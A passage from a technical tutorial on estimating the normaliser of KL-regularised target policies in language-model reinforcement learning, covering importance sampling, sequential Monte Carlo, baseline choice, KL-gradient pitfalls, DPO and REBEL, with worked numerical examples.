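ICov_M = ∫₀^M Cov_t dt.

Estimating Z to within a fraction ε requires M/ε samples, up to constant factors, where M is large enough that ICov_M/M is at most ε.

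In the running example at β = 0.1, correct responses have a density ratio of 9.996 and make up 99.96% of the target. The coverage is therefore 0.9996 until M reaches 9.996 and zero afterwards, and the integrated coverage stops growing at 9.99. An accuracy of 10% requires M to be about 100 and N about 1,000. This agrees with the variance calculation, which gives 899 samples for a standard error of 10%. If the reference model solved the prompt once in a thousand attempts, the variance calculation would give about 91,000 samples.

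They agree because the area under the coverage curve, taken out to infinity, is the average density ratio under the target. This average is one plus the relative variance of the weights, which is also called the χ² divergence. The χ² and KL divergences are both f-divergences, which average a convex function of the density ratio. Block and Shetty convert a bound D on such a divergence into a number of samples. They do the same for the related task of drawing one response whose distribution is within ε of the target in total variation, the largest difference in the probability of any event.

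| What is known about π* and π_ref | Samples to estimate Z within a fraction ε | Samples to draw one response within ε of π* |
|---|---|---|
| Density ratio at most M | M/ε² | M log(1/ε) |
| χ² divergence at most D, with D at least 1 | D/ε² | (D/ε) log(1/ε) |
| KL divergence at most D | exp(cD/ε)/ε | exp(cD/ε) log(1/ε) |

The entries leave out constant factors, and c is a constant. The KL row gives a much larger count than Chatterjee and Diaconis's exp(KL) because it divides the exponent by ε. Suppose that the responses supplying a fraction ε of Z all have density ratio M. They add only about ε log M to the KL divergence, so with a divergence of D, M can be as large as exp(D/ε). The reference policy generates such responses with probability ε/M, so it takes M/ε draws on average to see one. Chatterjee and Diaconis get a smaller count when the logarithm of the density ratio stays close to its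 average, which rules out this case.

Block and Shetty also prove lower bounds that match the sample counts for estimation, up to constants, for the worst distributions each condition allows. In general, then, no other formula applied to the same samples and weights can reduce these counts by more than a constant factor. An individual prompt can still need far fewer samples than the worst case.

For their upper bounds, they split the samples into groups, average within each group and take the median of the averages instead of the plain mean, which protects against a single huge weight. The number of groups is 8 log(1/δ) for a failure probability of δ, or 24 groups for 5%. This suits large samples but is a poor choice for a rollout group. If a trainer splits 15 responses from the running example into three groups of five, the median equals 1 in 63% of batches, whereas the plain mean equals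 1 in 21%.

If underestimating Z is the main worry, a one-sided method needs fewer samples. It takes a high quantile of the weights instead of their mean. In the running example, about 100 samples, up to constants, are enough to make an underestimate of more than 10% unlikely. But the estimate can be ten times too high, which adds 2.3 to log Z.

### Drawing from the target is easier

The last two columns of the table differ most when the density ratio has a known upper bound. The running example shows this at an accuracy of 1% for each task. Drawing a response from the target policy requires finding only one correct answer, and 44 reference responses contain at least one 99% of the time. Estimating Z to a standard error of 1% requires measuring how often correct answers occur, which takes about 90,000 responses.

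Block and Shetty emphasise this because it differs from many classical counting problems, where approximate sampling and approximate counting are about equally hard.

The gap between the number of samples needed to estimate Z and to draw a response is narrower at the accuracy training is likely to need. The regression target contains r/β, which here is 0 or 10, so an error of a few tenths in log Z is comparatively small. Estimating Z with a standard error of 50% takes 36 samples, while drawing a response with matching accuracy takes 7. Under a KL bound, drawing a response needs fewer samples by a factor of only about 1/ε, and both tasks are exponentially hard.

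### Sampling from another policy

All of these counts depend on how far the target is from the policy that supplies the samples, and that policy doesn't have to be π_ref. Let the proposal μ be any policy that can write every response the target can. Importance sampling draws responses from μ and corrects for the change in its weights:

w(y) = π_ref(y|x) exp(r(x,y)/β) / μ(y|x).

The average of w(y) under μ is still exactly Z(x). If μ were the target policy, every weight would equal Z(x) and one sample would suffice. In the running example, a proposal that is correct half the time, but keeps the reference model's proportions among correct responses and among incorrect ones, cuts the relative variance from 8.99 to 1.00. The chance that 16 responses are all wrong falls from 18.5% to about 1 in 65,000.

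During training, the obvious proposal is the current policy π. The log-weight of a response is then r/β minus the log-ratio, so the log-weight and the residual add up to log Z(x). The average log-weight over the policy's own responses is J(π)/β, which is below log Z(x) by KL(π || π*). Averaging N weights before taking the logarithm gives a lower bound that rises towards log Z(x) as N grows. The first row of the earlier table is the case N = 1 with π = π_ref, where J/β = 0.1/0.1 = 1.

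A partly trained policy can still be a misleading proposal. Suppose correct answers come in two forms that are equally common under π_ref, and training has pushed the policy to write the first form 99.98% of the time. Nearly every batch of 16 then contains only that form. The weights in such a batch are identical, so the estimate looks perfect, but log Ẑ is 7.00 instead of 7.70 because half of Z is missing. Variation in the log-ratio also makes the estimate noisier. If the residuals are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 3, the relative variance of the weights is e^9 − 1, or about 8,100, by the same formula as for normal rewards.

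When no single proposal is close enough to the target, *Importance Sampling and Necessary Sample Size* (2016) suggests approaching the target in steps, which it calls tempering. For the normal rewards with σ = 1, raising 1/β from 0 to 10 in ten equal steps makes Z the product of ten ratios of successive normalisers. The weights for each ratio have a relative variance of only 1.72, so with 1,000 samples per step, or 10,000 in total, the product has a standard error of 13%. However, the samples for each step have to come from the target policy of the step before, which a trained network only approximates.

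### Self-normalised estimates

Often a trainer wants an average under the target policy, such as its expected reward, rather than Z itself. The self-normalised estimate divides each weight by the sum of the weights in the batch and uses the results as probabilities:

E[f(y)] under π* ≈ Σ_i w(y_i) f(y_i) / Σ_j w(y_j).

The unknown Z(x) cancels, and the sum in the denominator, divided by N, is the earlier estimate of Z(x). Methods that weight responses by exponentiated reward use the same construction.

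This estimate has the same weakness. In the running example with 16 reference responses, the target's estimated accuracy is 0 in every empty batch and averages 81% over all batches, while its true accuracy is 99.96%. Chatterjee and Diaconis find essentially the same exp(KL) threshold for this estimate as for the plain one.

A learned proposal helps most when the target consists of outputs the current policy now rarely produces, because the policy's own samples then contain little information about them. Zhao, Brekelmans and colleagues (2025), in *Reducing the Probability of Undesirable Outputs in Language Models Using Probabilistic Inference*, build such a target by weighting the current policy's responses towards low reward. They train a second model to write these responses, correct its samples with self-normalised weights, and lower their probability under the main policy. They isolated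 this effect in a tiny test, with one prompt and two-token outputs, where they could compute the probability of offensive words exactly. Standard reinforcement learning reduced that probability quickly and then stalled, whereas their method kept reducing it, at almost the same average reward and with the same number of samples.

### Sequential Monte Carlo

Importance sampling weights a response only when it is complete. Sequential Monte Carlo generates N partial responses in parallel and periodically copies the promising ones and discards the others. *Probabilistic Inference in Language Models via Twisted Sequential Monte Carlo* (Zhao, Brekelmans and colleagues, 2024) applies this method to language models, using a learned function ψ_t, called the twist, to score a partial response of t tokens. The ideal twist is the average of exp(r/β) over the reference model's possible continuations, which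 is the normaliser for the problem of completing the response from that point.

Each step has three parts. The sampler adds a token to every partial response, drawing it from a proposal μ. It then gives each one the weight

w_t = [π_ref(next token)/μ(next token)] × ψ_t/ψ_{t−1},

and finally it draws N partial responses from the current set, with replacement and in proportion to these weights. At the last token, the true exp(r/β) takes the place of the twist. The estimate of Z(x) is the product, over all steps, of the average weight at that step. The intermediate twists cancel, so the estimate is unbiased even when they are inaccurate. Bad twists only make it noisier.

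Suppose the reference model in the running example begins with a sound approach 20% of the time, and that half of the attempts with a sound beginning succeed while all the rest fail. Plain sampling with N = 16 finds no correct answer in 18.5% of batches. With accurate twists, the sampler fills the batch with copies of the sound beginnings, so it almost always succeeds if at least one of the 16 original beginnings was sound. All 16 are unsound in only 2.8% of batches.

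The twist can also guide the choice of tokens. Multiplying the reference model's next-token probabilities by ψ_t and renormalising over the vocabulary gives the proposal whose weights vary least at each step. In the example, sampling from this proposal would select the sound approach 99.96% of the time.

Zhao and colleagues tested both uses on a 33-million-parameter model that generates children's stories. Their target was stories that a classifier rated more than 99% likely to be toxic. These are so rare that finding one by plain sampling could take hundreds of thousands of attempts, and importance sampling from the original model generally found none. Resampling with learned twists estimated log Z accurately once N was large. Using the twists in the proposal achieved the same accuracy with an N orders of magnitude smaller, and adding resampling then made no difference.

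### Bounds from above

The estimators described so far underestimate log Z on average, so a low estimate could mean that log Z is small or that the estimate is poor. Zhao and colleagues show that a single exact sample from the target policy also gives an upper bound. For plain sampling, the batch consists of the exact sample and N − 1 responses drawn from the proposal, and the logarithm of the mean weight is at least log Z in expectation. For sequential Monte Carlo, the sampler keeps a copy of the exact sample through every resampling step.

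With N = 16 in the running example, the lower bound averages 6.33 and the upper bound 8.03, on either side of 7.70. A narrow gap guarantees that drawing one response from the batch, in proportion to the weights, is close to drawing from the target.

If the highest possible reward r_max is known, rejection sampling can produce the exact sample. It draws responses from the reference policy and accepts each with probability exp((r − r_max)/β). This takes about ten attempts in the running example, but becomes impractical when high rewards are very rare.

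Once log Z is known, it can be used to measure the KL divergence between the target π* and any trained policy μ in both directions. Zhao and colleagues did this for several training methods. On a task of filling in 15 tokens before a given continuation, the average KL(π* || μ) was 14.1 for PPO, 8.9 for their contrastive method for learning twists, and 4.9 for distributional policy gradient, which trains on samples from the target. By the exp(KL) rule, estimating Z would take over a million samples from the PPO policy, about 7,000 from the twisted proposal and about 130 from the distributional policy gradient policy. PPO minimises the divergence in the other direction, KL(μ || π*), which gives little penalty for leaving out parts of the target. On an easier story task, PPO's KL(π* || μ) was only 1.3, so its disadvantage depends on the target. These experiments used small models and short texts,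 whereas reasoning responses run to thousands of tokens.

With several exact samples, a trainer can estimate Z rather than only bound it. *A unifying view of contrastive learning, importance sampling, and bridge sampling* (Martino, 2026) reviews methods that combine samples from the target, π*, and the proposal, π_ref. One of them, noise-contrastive estimation, treats the problem as classification. With equal numbers of responses from π* and π_ref, the probability that a response came from π* is exp(r/β)/(exp(r/β) + Z). The method estimates Z as the value that best predicts where each response came from.

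Suppose a trainer has eight correct responses from the target, and eight from the reference model that all happen to be wrong. The plain estimate of log Z from the reference responses is 0. The classifier needs a Z well below 22,026 to recognise the first group and well above 1 to recognise the second. The Z that best fits both groups is the square root of 22,026, which gives a log Z of 5. This is still below the true value of 7.70, but much closer than the plain estimate.

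## How an error in the normaliser changes the gradient

Fitting the squared residual requires an estimate of log Z(x), which is often wrong. In the running example at β = 0.1, an estimate from 16 samples is 1.36 too low on average. Such an error changes only the noise in the gradient if the responses come from the current policy, but otherwise it also pushes the probability of every sampled response up or down.

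### The gradient of the squared residual

Replace log Z(x) with an arbitrary constant c(x), the same for every response to a prompt, and draw the responses from a distribution μ. The loss is

L = ½ E[(log π(y|x) − log π_ref(y|x) − r(x,y)/β + c(x))²], with y drawn from μ.

Training software treats the sampled responses as fixed data, so only log π(y|x) depends on the parameters. The chain rule gives

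∇L = E[(log π(y|x) − log π_ref(y|x) − r(x,y)/β + c(x)) ∇ log π(y|x)], with y drawn from μ.

The vector ∇ log π(y|x) points in the direction that makes y more likely. Training moves against ∇L, so it raises the probability of responses with a negative bracket and lowers the others. Separating out the error in c gives

∇L = (gradient with the true log Z) + (c(x) − log Z(x)) E[∇ log π(y|x)], with y drawn from μ.

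### Responses from the current policy

When μ is the current policy π, the last average is zero. Each term π(y|x) ∇ log π(y|x) equals ∇π(y|x), and the probabilities always sum to one, so their gradients sum to zero. The constant therefore disappears for any c, including zero, and the rest is exactly the gradient of KL(π || π*), which equals −1/β times the gradient of the objective J.

*Self-Play Preference Optimization for Language Model Alignment* (Wu, Sun and colleagues, 2024) uses this to interpret its regression loss as a policy gradient with an arbitrary baseline. (The paper's formula omits a factor of ½, which only rescales the step.) The same argument applies to the reinforcement learning methods that never compute Z(x). REINFORCE, the simplest of them, multiplies each response's ∇ log π by its reward minus a baseline. The baseline is the critic's estimate in PPO, the group's average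 reward in GRPO, and the average reward of the other responses in leave-one-out REINFORCE. These baselines play the role that β log Z(x) plays in the regression, but on-policy they don't have to equal it.

The argument requires c to be independent of the response it multiplies. A group average is not independent, because it includes the response's own reward, but *Baselines and Score Centering in Policy Gradient Estimation* (Han and Hu, 2026) shows that this only multiplies the expected reward gradient by (G − 1)/G for a group of G responses, a 6% reduction when G is 16. Using log Ẑ from the same 16 responses has a larger effect. In the running example at β = 0.1, log Ẑ averages 8.03 when a given response is correct and 6.15 when it is wrong, which shrinks the first expected step by 19%. A leave-one-out estimate avoids this.

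The constant also matters within any single batch. If all 16 responses are wrong and the policy still equals the reference, c = 0 produces no update, while c = log Z pushes down the probability of all 16. The two choices give the same update only on average over many batches.

### Responses from anywhere else

When μ differs from π, the average of ∇ log π(y|x) over responses sampled from μ is generally not zero. It equals −∇KL(μ || π), the direction that makes the policy imitate μ. Underestimating log Z therefore adds a term that pushes up the probability of every sampled response, good or bad, and overestimating it adds a term that pushes those probabilities down.

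This example uses β = 0.5 and has three responses. A is correct, and B and C are wrong. The reference model generates A 10% of the time, B 30% and C 60%. The policy has one adjustable score, or logit, for each response and starts out identical to the reference model. The off-policy dataset contains equal numbers of A and B, and no C. The table shows the first update to each logit at a learning rate of 1.

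| Constant c | On-policy update (A, B, C) | Off-policy update (A, B, C) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (too low) | +0.18, −0.06, −0.12 | +0.90, −0.30, −0.60 |
| 0.494 (log Z) | +0.18, −0.06, −0.12 | +0.70, −0.40, −0.30 |
| 2 (too high) | +0.18, −0.06, −0.12 | +0.10, −0.70, +0.60 |

With c = 0, B's residual is zero, so the update only trains the model to imitate the correct answer, A. B's logit still falls, because A's gain comes from B and C, but it falls less than it should. With c = 2, A's residual is zero, so the update only discourages B. Most of the probability B loses goes to C, an equally wrong answer that never appeared in the data.

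*Asymmetric REINFORCE for off-Policy Reinforcement Learning* (Arnal, Narozniak and colleagues, 2025) describes the same extremes for rewards of 0 and 1. A baseline of 0 amounts to supervised learning on the successes, and a baseline of 1 amounts to learning only from mistakes.

The distortion remains if training continues to convergence. Richemond, Tang and colleagues (2024), in *Offline Regularised Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models Alignment*, derive the policy that minimises the loss when c is wrong. In this notation it satisfies

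π(y|x) ∝ π_ref(y|x) exp(r(x,y)/β + λ π(y|x)/μ(y|x)),

where λ is the average of the bracket over the training data. They also show that log π(y|x) differs from log π*(y|x) by at most twice the largest value of |λ(1 − π(y|x)/μ(y|x))|. The bound is zero if λ is zero or if the final policy matches the data.

Suppose all the training responses for the running example come from the reference model. At β = 0.5 the target's accuracy is 45.1% and its score J is 0.247. With c = 0, training converges to an accuracy of 29.5% and a score of 0.221. With c = 2 the accuracy is 87.4%, but the KL penalty is so large that the score is 0.051, worse than the untrained model's 0.1, so judging the run by accuracy alone would be misleading.

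Cao, Yuan and Xie (2026), in *Anatomy of Off-Policy Policy Gradient*, ask more generally which off-policy updates leave π* unchanged once training has reached it. Without a KL penalty, the update needs importance weights for whole responses. A KL penalty allows the update to use a baseline that equals V*(x) at the optimum instead, because at π* the reward minus β times the log-ratio equals V*(x) for every response. The average of that quantity over the sampled responses is such a baseline, and computing it doesn't require an estimate of Z. The proof assumes that the next state depends only on the tokens written so far. If an agent's tools return random results, this assumption fails and π* is generally not a stationary point of the KL-based update.

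### Stale batches and clipped ratios

Training that starts on-policy can become off-policy, because many systems make several updates on each batch and only the first uses responses from the current policy. If the policy in the running example has moved from 10% to 20% accuracy at β = 0.5 while the batch still reflects 10%, setting c = 0 makes the next expected step 37% smaller than it would be with the true log Z.

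In principle, multiplying each term by the importance weight π(y|x)/μ(y|x) makes the average of ∇ log π zero again. But the weight for a whole response is the product of its per-token ratios, so it can vary by orders of magnitude, and trainers usually cap it.

In the same example, the ratios are 2 for a correct response and 0.89 for a wrong one. For a policy with a single logit for being correct, the correct responses contribute 0.1 × 2 × 0.8 = 0.16 to the weighted average of ∇ log π, and the wrong ones contribute −0.16. Capping the ratio at 1.2 reduces the correct responses' contribution to 0.096, so the average becomes −0.064 instead of zero, and c affects the expected gradient again.

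Han and Hu show that subtracting the group's average reward removes this bias when the trainer caps one ratio per response. The estimate becomes a covariance between the reward and the weighted gradient, which doesn't change when a constant is added to every reward. Many implementations instead use a separate ratio for each token. In that case, a bias remains after subtracting the group average whenever the reward is correlated with the average capped gradient along the response. Computing the average capped gradient over the vocabulary at each token and subtracting it removes this bias, and is feasible because the sum has only one term per vocabulary entry.

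The importance ratios may matter less than clipping, which stops updates when a token's probability has moved too far. In *Group-Relative REINFORCE Is Secretly an Off-Policy Algorithm*, Yao, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on GSM8K with stale data. Removing the ratios but keeping clipping made almost no difference, while plain REINFORCE, which has neither, collapsed.

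### Setting the constant low on purpose

Underestimating log Z pushes the model to imitate the sampling policy, so a trainer might do it deliberately to keep off-policy training stable. Arnal and colleagues do the equivalent in AsymRE, a version of REINFORCE without importance ratios or a KL penalty, by setting the baseline below the average reward. In a squared-residual loss, lowering the baseline by 0.1 at β = 0.1 is the same as underestimating log Z by 1.

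For a policy with a separate logit for each response, the final policy provably improves on the sampling policy μ and keeps a range of responses as long as the baseline V is below μ's average reward. If V equals that average, the policy usually collapses onto the single response y with the largest μ(y)(r(y) − V), where r(y) is the reward.

In an example from Yao and colleagues, three actions have rewards of 0, 0.8 and 1, and the sampling policy chooses them 30%, 60% and 10% of the time. With the baseline set to the average reward, 0.58, training converges to the second action because the best one is too rare in the data. By Arnal and colleagues' formula, the best action keeps some probability only if the baseline is below 0.4, so a small reduction from the average is not always enough. With a baseline of 0, the best action ends up with 17% of the probability.

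Arnal and colleagues also trained Llama 3.1 8B on the MATH dataset, with rewards of 1 and −1 and a sampling policy refreshed every 250 updates. Training accuracy improved as the baseline rose towards the group average, but all seven runs with the baseline at the average eventually collapsed. Runs with the baseline 0.1 lower were more stable. The lack of a KL penalty probably makes the collapse more severe. In the squared residual, the log-ratio grows as the policy moves away from the reference and eventually stops that movement, so the distortion above was finite even at c = 2.

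Cao and colleagues add the penalty back and view deliberate underestimation more favourably. Lowering the baseline adds ordinary supervised training on the sampled responses to the unshifted update. They prove that this protects against overrating responses that the data barely covers. With the shift, their guarantee requires the data to cover only the policy used for comparison, rather than every policy under consideration. In their analysis the shift is proportional to 1/√n for n prompts, so π* is still nearly a stationary point when n is large.

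*Tapered Off-Policy REINFORCE* (2025) finds a similar effect when the trainer truncates importance ratios. A negative baseline acts like a soft KL penalty, discouraging the policy from giving a response much more probability than the sampling policy did. A positive baseline makes the policy more deterministic.

*Stabilizing Off-policy LLM Optimization with Prefix Importance Ratio* (2026) provides an independent comparison of AsymRE and GRPO on seven maths benchmarks, with mixed results. AsymRE averaged 48.4 and GRPO 46.4. AsymRE scored higher on four benchmarks, including MATH500 (79.2 to 70.2) and GSM8K (85.8 to 80.4), but lower on AMC23, AIME24 and AIME25 (14.2 to 18.5 on AIME25). The methods differ in more than their baselines, so the result is weak evidence about the effect of the baseline shift.

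### The least noisy baseline

On-policy, the best constant is the one that minimises variance. Write a(y) = r(x,y) − β[log π(y|x) − log π_ref(y|x)] for the reward after the penalty. One response gives the estimate (a(y) − b) ∇ log π(y|x) of the gradient of J. Its mean doesn't depend on b, so minimising the variance means minimising E[(a(y) − b)² ‖∇ log π(y|x)‖²]. Setting the derivative with respect to b to zero gives

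b = E[a(y) ‖∇ log π(y|x)‖²] / E[‖∇ log π(y|x)‖²], with y drawn from π.

The baseline that minimises the variance of the gradient estimate is an average of the penalised reward that gives more weight to responses with large gradients. Using a baseline that differs from this average by d adds d² E[‖∇ log π(y|x)‖²] to the variance.

Wu and colleagues call the soft value V*(x) the "best possible baseline". This is true when π = π*, because a(y) then equals V*(x) for every response and the noise vanishes. Earlier in training, V*(x) can be a poor baseline.

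At the start of training, a policy with a single logit for being correct has the same accuracy, p, as the reference model. With a baseline b, the variance of its gradient estimate is p(1 − p)(1 − p − b)², which is lowest when b = 1 − p.

| β = 0.5 | p = 0.1 | p = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Best baseline, 1 − p | 0.9 | 0.2 |
| V* | 0.247 | 0.905 |
| Variance with no baseline | 0.073 | 0.006 |
| Variance with the mean reward | 0.058 | 0.058 |
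| Variance with V* | 0.038 | 0.080 |

V* is a better baseline than the mean reward for the hard prompt, but it is the worst of the three for the easy one. *ABC* (2026) uses the same two-outcome policy to show that even the exact expected reward is worse than no baseline when accuracy exceeds two-thirds.

When there are many responses, each rare and with its own logit, their gradients have nearly equal lengths. The best baseline is then close to J(π), the average of a(y), so V* is too high by about β KL(π || π*). In the running example with β = 0.1, using V* as the baseline at the start of training makes the variance six times as large.

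A real network matches neither case. Han and Hu point out that squared gradient norms grow with response length and that length is correlated with reward, so the mean reward may also be far from the optimal baseline. For importance-weighted updates, the average must also weight each response by its squared importance ratio. *Stable Asynchrony* (2026) therefore computes its baseline from both the ratios and the gradient norms.

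### Errors in differentiating the KL penalty

The identity that removes c on-policy can also remove the KL penalty by accident. Policy-gradient trainers often estimate the penalty from sampled responses, add the estimate to the loss and differentiate it automatically. Tang and Munos (2025) show in *On a few pitfalls in KL divergence gradient estimation for RL* that this usually gives the wrong gradient, because the computed gradient omits the policy's effect on which responses are sampled. They identify such errors in open-source projects and in the published pseudocode for GRPO.

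Three common estimates of the KL divergence have different gradients. The log-ratio is unbiased, but its gradient is ∇ log π(y|x), which averages to zero. Adding π_ref(y|x)/π(y|x) − 1 reduces the variance without changing the mean, but gives the gradient of the reversed divergence, KL(π_ref || π). Half the squared log-ratio is biased, but it gives the correct gradient on-policy. It is the squared-residual loss with the reward and the constant both set to zero.

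The reversed divergence has a different optimum, π(y|x) = β π_ref(y|x)/(κ − r(x,y)), where κ makes the probabilities sum to one. The last two columns show the accuracy at the optimum for the running example.

| Term in the loss | Penalty it applies | β = 0.5 | β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log-ratio | None | 100% | 100% |
| Log-ratio + π_ref/π − 1 | KL(π_ref ‖ π) | 58.5% | 91.1% |
| ½ (log-ratio)² | KL(π ‖ π_ref) | 45.1% | 99.96% |

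Tang and Munos ran small experiments in which they could compute everything exactly. Gradient descent on the plain log-ratio increased the divergence, probably because the updates were pure noise. When they added a reward, training with the variance-reduced estimate converged to the optimum for the reversed divergence instead of π*.

The squared estimate is correct only for responses from the current policy. Richemond and colleagues keep the squared log-ratio in their offline method, but note that its gradient no longer matches that of the KL divergence when the responses come from another source.

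Adding up a separate KL loss for each token causes a further error. An early token affects which later tokens the model writes, and so how far those tokens depart from the reference. The per-token losses leave out this effect, so they give only part of the gradient even when each one is correct. One remedy multiplies each token's ∇ log π by the sum of the log-ratios from that token to the end of the response. Tang and Munos find that a correct KL gradient makes a significant difference when the divergence is large, as in on-policy distillation, where a model learns to match a teacher on its own responses.

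## Cancelling the normaliser by comparing responses

In off-policy training, an error in log Z(x) adds the same amount to the residual of every response to a prompt. Subtracting one response's residual from another's cancels that amount, so a loss that compares two responses to the same prompt needs no estimate of Z(x). DPO is the best-known example. However, such a loss constrains only the difference between the two responses' log-ratios, not their individual values, and in practice both responses often become less likely during training.

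### From preferences to DPO

A preference dataset contains prompts, two responses to each, and a label for the response that a person or a judging model preferred. The usual statistical model of such labels is the Bradley-Terry model of 1952. It gives each response a reward and assumes

P(y₁ beats y₂) = σ(r(x,y₁) − r(x,y₂)),

where σ(t) = 1/(1 + exp(−t)) is the logistic function. Two responses with equal rewards each win half the time. A response with a lead of 1 wins 73% of the time, and one with a lead of 3 wins 95%.

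Conventional RLHF fits a reward model to these labels and then trains the policy against it. Rafailov and colleagues merge the two steps. They rearrange the formula for the target policy so that the reward stands alone:

r(x,y) = β h*(y) + β log Z(x),

where h*(y) is the target's log-ratio. The Bradley-Terry model uses only the difference between two rewards, and both rewards contain the same β log Z(x). Therefore

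r(x,y₁) − r(x,y₂) = β [h*(y₁) − h*(y₂)].

DPO puts the trainable policy, with log-ratio h(y), in place of the target and maximises the likelihood of the labels. For a preferred response y_w and a rejected response y_l, the loss is

L = −log σ(β [h(y_w) − h(y_l)]).

Minimising it takes no reward model and no sampling during training. Its gradient is

∇L = −β σ(β [h(y_l) − h(y_w)]) [∇ log π(y_w|x) − ∇ log π(y_l|x)].

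Each step pushes the probability of the preferred response up and that of the rejected one down. The weight on the step is large when the policy ranks the pair wrongly, and it shrinks as the gap between the log-ratios widens. When Rafailov and colleagues removed this weight, the model's text degenerated. In their summarisation test on a 6-billion-parameter model, GPT-4 chose DPO's summaries over human-written ones about 61% of the time, compared with 57% for PPO's.

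### One pair in numbers

In the running example at β = 0.5, a correct response has reward 1 and a wrong one has reward 0, so under the Bradley-Terry model raters choose the correct response 73.1% of the time. The target's log-ratios are 2 − 0.494 = 1.506 for the correct response and −0.494 for the wrong one. Multiplying by β gives 0.753 and −0.247. Adding β log Z = 0.247 to each would recover the rewards, but the difference is 1 with or without this term.

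Training starts with a gap of zero and a loss of log 2, or 0.693. The average loss reaches its minimum of 0.582 at a gap of 2. There, the 73.1% of labels that favour the correct response each act to widen the gap with a weight of 0.269, and the other 26.9% each act to narrow it with a weight of 0.731, so the two effects balance.

That balance requires raters who sometimes disagree. If a checker labels the pairs and the correct response always wins, widening the gap always lowers the loss, so no finite gap minimises it. Unanimous labels imply an infinite difference in reward, which outweighs the KL penalty at any β. Identity preference optimisation (IPO) avoids this by replacing the logistic loss with a squared error around a fixed gap. *Suan* (2026), which applies preference training to safety, presents IPO as a guard against overfitting.

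### Why the implicit reward has normaliser 1

Preference labels contain no information about Z(x). Adding any function of the prompt to every reward changes neither the Bradley-Terry probabilities nor the target policy. Rafailov and colleagues put rewards that differ only in this way in the same equivalence class, and a trainer needs to find only one member of the class.

DPO finds the member that has the form β h(y). To get it from any other member, subtract β log Z(x). If the reference policy gives every response a positive probability, each class contains exactly one reward of this form, so DPO can represent any set of Bradley-Terry preferences. The normaliser of this implicit reward is

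Σ_y π_ref(y|x) exp(β h(y)/β) = Σ_y π(y|x) = 1.

The policy's probabilities add up to one throughout training, so the implicit reward always has a normaliser of 1, even when the policy is poor. For the target in the running example, the sum is 0.1 × exp(1.506) + 0.9 × exp(−0.494) = 0.451 + 0.549 = 1.

Implicit rewards are therefore not comparable between prompts. Suppose the reference model solves a second, easier prompt 80% of the time. At β = 0.5, this prompt's log Z is 1.810, and a correct answer has an implicit reward of 0.095. On the prompt that the model solves 10% of the time, a correct answer has an implicit reward of 0.753, although both answers have a true reward of 1.

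### Regressing on differences and rankings

When numerical rewards are available, a trainer can keep the squared residual and still avoid Z(x). Gao, Chang and colleagues (2024), in *REBEL*, start from the single-response regression, note that it contains the normaliser, and subtract two responses to the same prompt. Their loss is

(β [h(y) − h(y′)] − [r(x,y) − r(x,y′)])²,

which equals β² times the squared difference between the two residuals. In the running example at β = 0.5, the residuals start at −1.51 and +0.49, and the difference is −2 whatever value the trainer believes log Z has. (Averaging this loss over all pairs in a rollout group turns it into a variance, which links it to methods that subtract a group average.)

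REBEL works in rounds. In each round, the previous policy serves as π_ref, and for each prompt the trainer samples one response from it and another from a base distribution, which can be a fixed dataset or the same policy. Gradient descent then fits the new policy to the difference between the two responses' rewards. Gao and colleagues show that a single approximate step of this regression amounts to a policy gradient in which each response's reward acts as a baseline for the other's. They also prove that after T rounds, one of the policies falls short of any comparison policy by at most a term of order √(1/T) + √(Cε), where ε is the average squared error of the regression and C is the largest ratio between the comparison policy's probability of a response and the base distribution's. The regression therefore has to be accurate only on the kind of responses it trains on, provided the base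 distribution covers the comparison policy.

Unlike DPO, REBEL uses the size of the reward difference. A correct and a wrong answer give a target gap of 1/β, which is finite even when the labels never disagree. Gao and colleagues tested whether this information helps by running DPO in the same loop with labels that recorded only which response scored higher. On Reddit summarisation with a 2.8-billion-parameter model, this version of DPO beat human summaries 63.1% of the time, compared with 67.4% for PPO and 70.2% for REBEL. DPO trained on the original preference dataset scored 53.7%. At 6.9 billion parameters, REBEL scored 78.1%, PPO 77.6%, and leave-one-out REINFORCE with four samples 77.9%. The PPO and REINFORCE figures at this size come from other papers, and the differences between the three methods are within the noise. The evidence therefore supports using reward differences over binary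 labels, but it shows no clear advantage for REBEL over methods that have no normaliser to cancel.

The normaliser also cancels in rankings of more than two responses. The Plackett-Luce model builds a ranking from the top down, drawing each response from those remaining with probability proportional to exp(r(x,y)). Adding β log Z(x) to every reward multiplies the numerator and every term of the denominator by Z(x)^β, which cancels. For one correct response with reward 1 and two wrong ones with reward 0, the probability that the correct one comes first is e/(e + 2) = 57.6%. The implicit rewards of 0.753, −0.247 and −0.247 give the same probability. Rafailov and colleagues derive the resulting loss, which reduces to DPO for two responses.

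### When the normaliser does not cancel

If a user rates only one response to a prompt, for example with a thumbs-up, there is no second equation to subtract, so log Z(x) remains in the equation linking the response's reward to its log-ratio. Methods for unpaired ratings, such as KTO and DRO, therefore have to supply a value for it.

Comparing responses to different prompts leaves β [log Z(x₁) − log Z(x₂)] behind. Correct answers to the 10% and 80% prompts above have equal rewards, but their log-ratios under the target are 1.506 and 0.190 respectively. A loss that ignored the normalisers would push these log-ratios together, so the model would improve too little on the hard prompt and too much on the easy one.

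Tasks with several steps, such as an agent using tools, are more complicated. Let the state s_t be everything that has happened before step t, and let a_t be the agent's next action. Each state has its own normaliser Z(s) and soft value V*(s) = β log Z(s). Under the target policy, the log-ratio h*(a_t) of an action satisfies

r(s_t,a_t) = β h*(a_t) + V*(s_t) − E[V*(s_{t+1})],

where the expectation covers the environment's possible replies. If the environment is deterministic, the expected next value is the actual one. Adding up the steps then cancels every soft value except V*(s₀), which two attempts at the same task share. Gao and colleagues accordingly note that their method extends to any deterministic process. A random environment leaves an extra term at each step, V*(s_{t+1}) − E[V*(s_{t+1})], which measures how lucky the attempt was.

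Suppose an agent calls a search tool that returns useful results half the time. With useful results, the reference model solves the task 20% of the time, and without them it never does. At β = 0.5, the soft values of the two states are 0.412 and 0. Compare a successful attempt with useful results, which has a reward of 1, to a failed attempt without them, which has a reward of 0. Luck in the search results accounts for 0.412 of the difference in reward, so the target's gap between the two log-ratios is (1 − 0.412)/0.5 ≈ 1.18. DPO would fit a gap of 2 because it attributes the whole difference to the agent's actions.

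Shi, Yuan and colleagues (2024), in *Direct Multi-Turn Preference Optimization for Language Agents*, go further and argue that DPO cannot cancel the normaliser in multi-step tasks at all, because it depends on the state. This is too strong for deterministic environments, but their repair is useful where feedback is random. They replace the penalty on the policy's choices in each state with a penalty on its occupancy measure, the discounted frequency with which it reaches each state and takes each action. The optimum is then

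d*(s,a) = d_ref(s,a) exp(r(s,a)/β) / Z,

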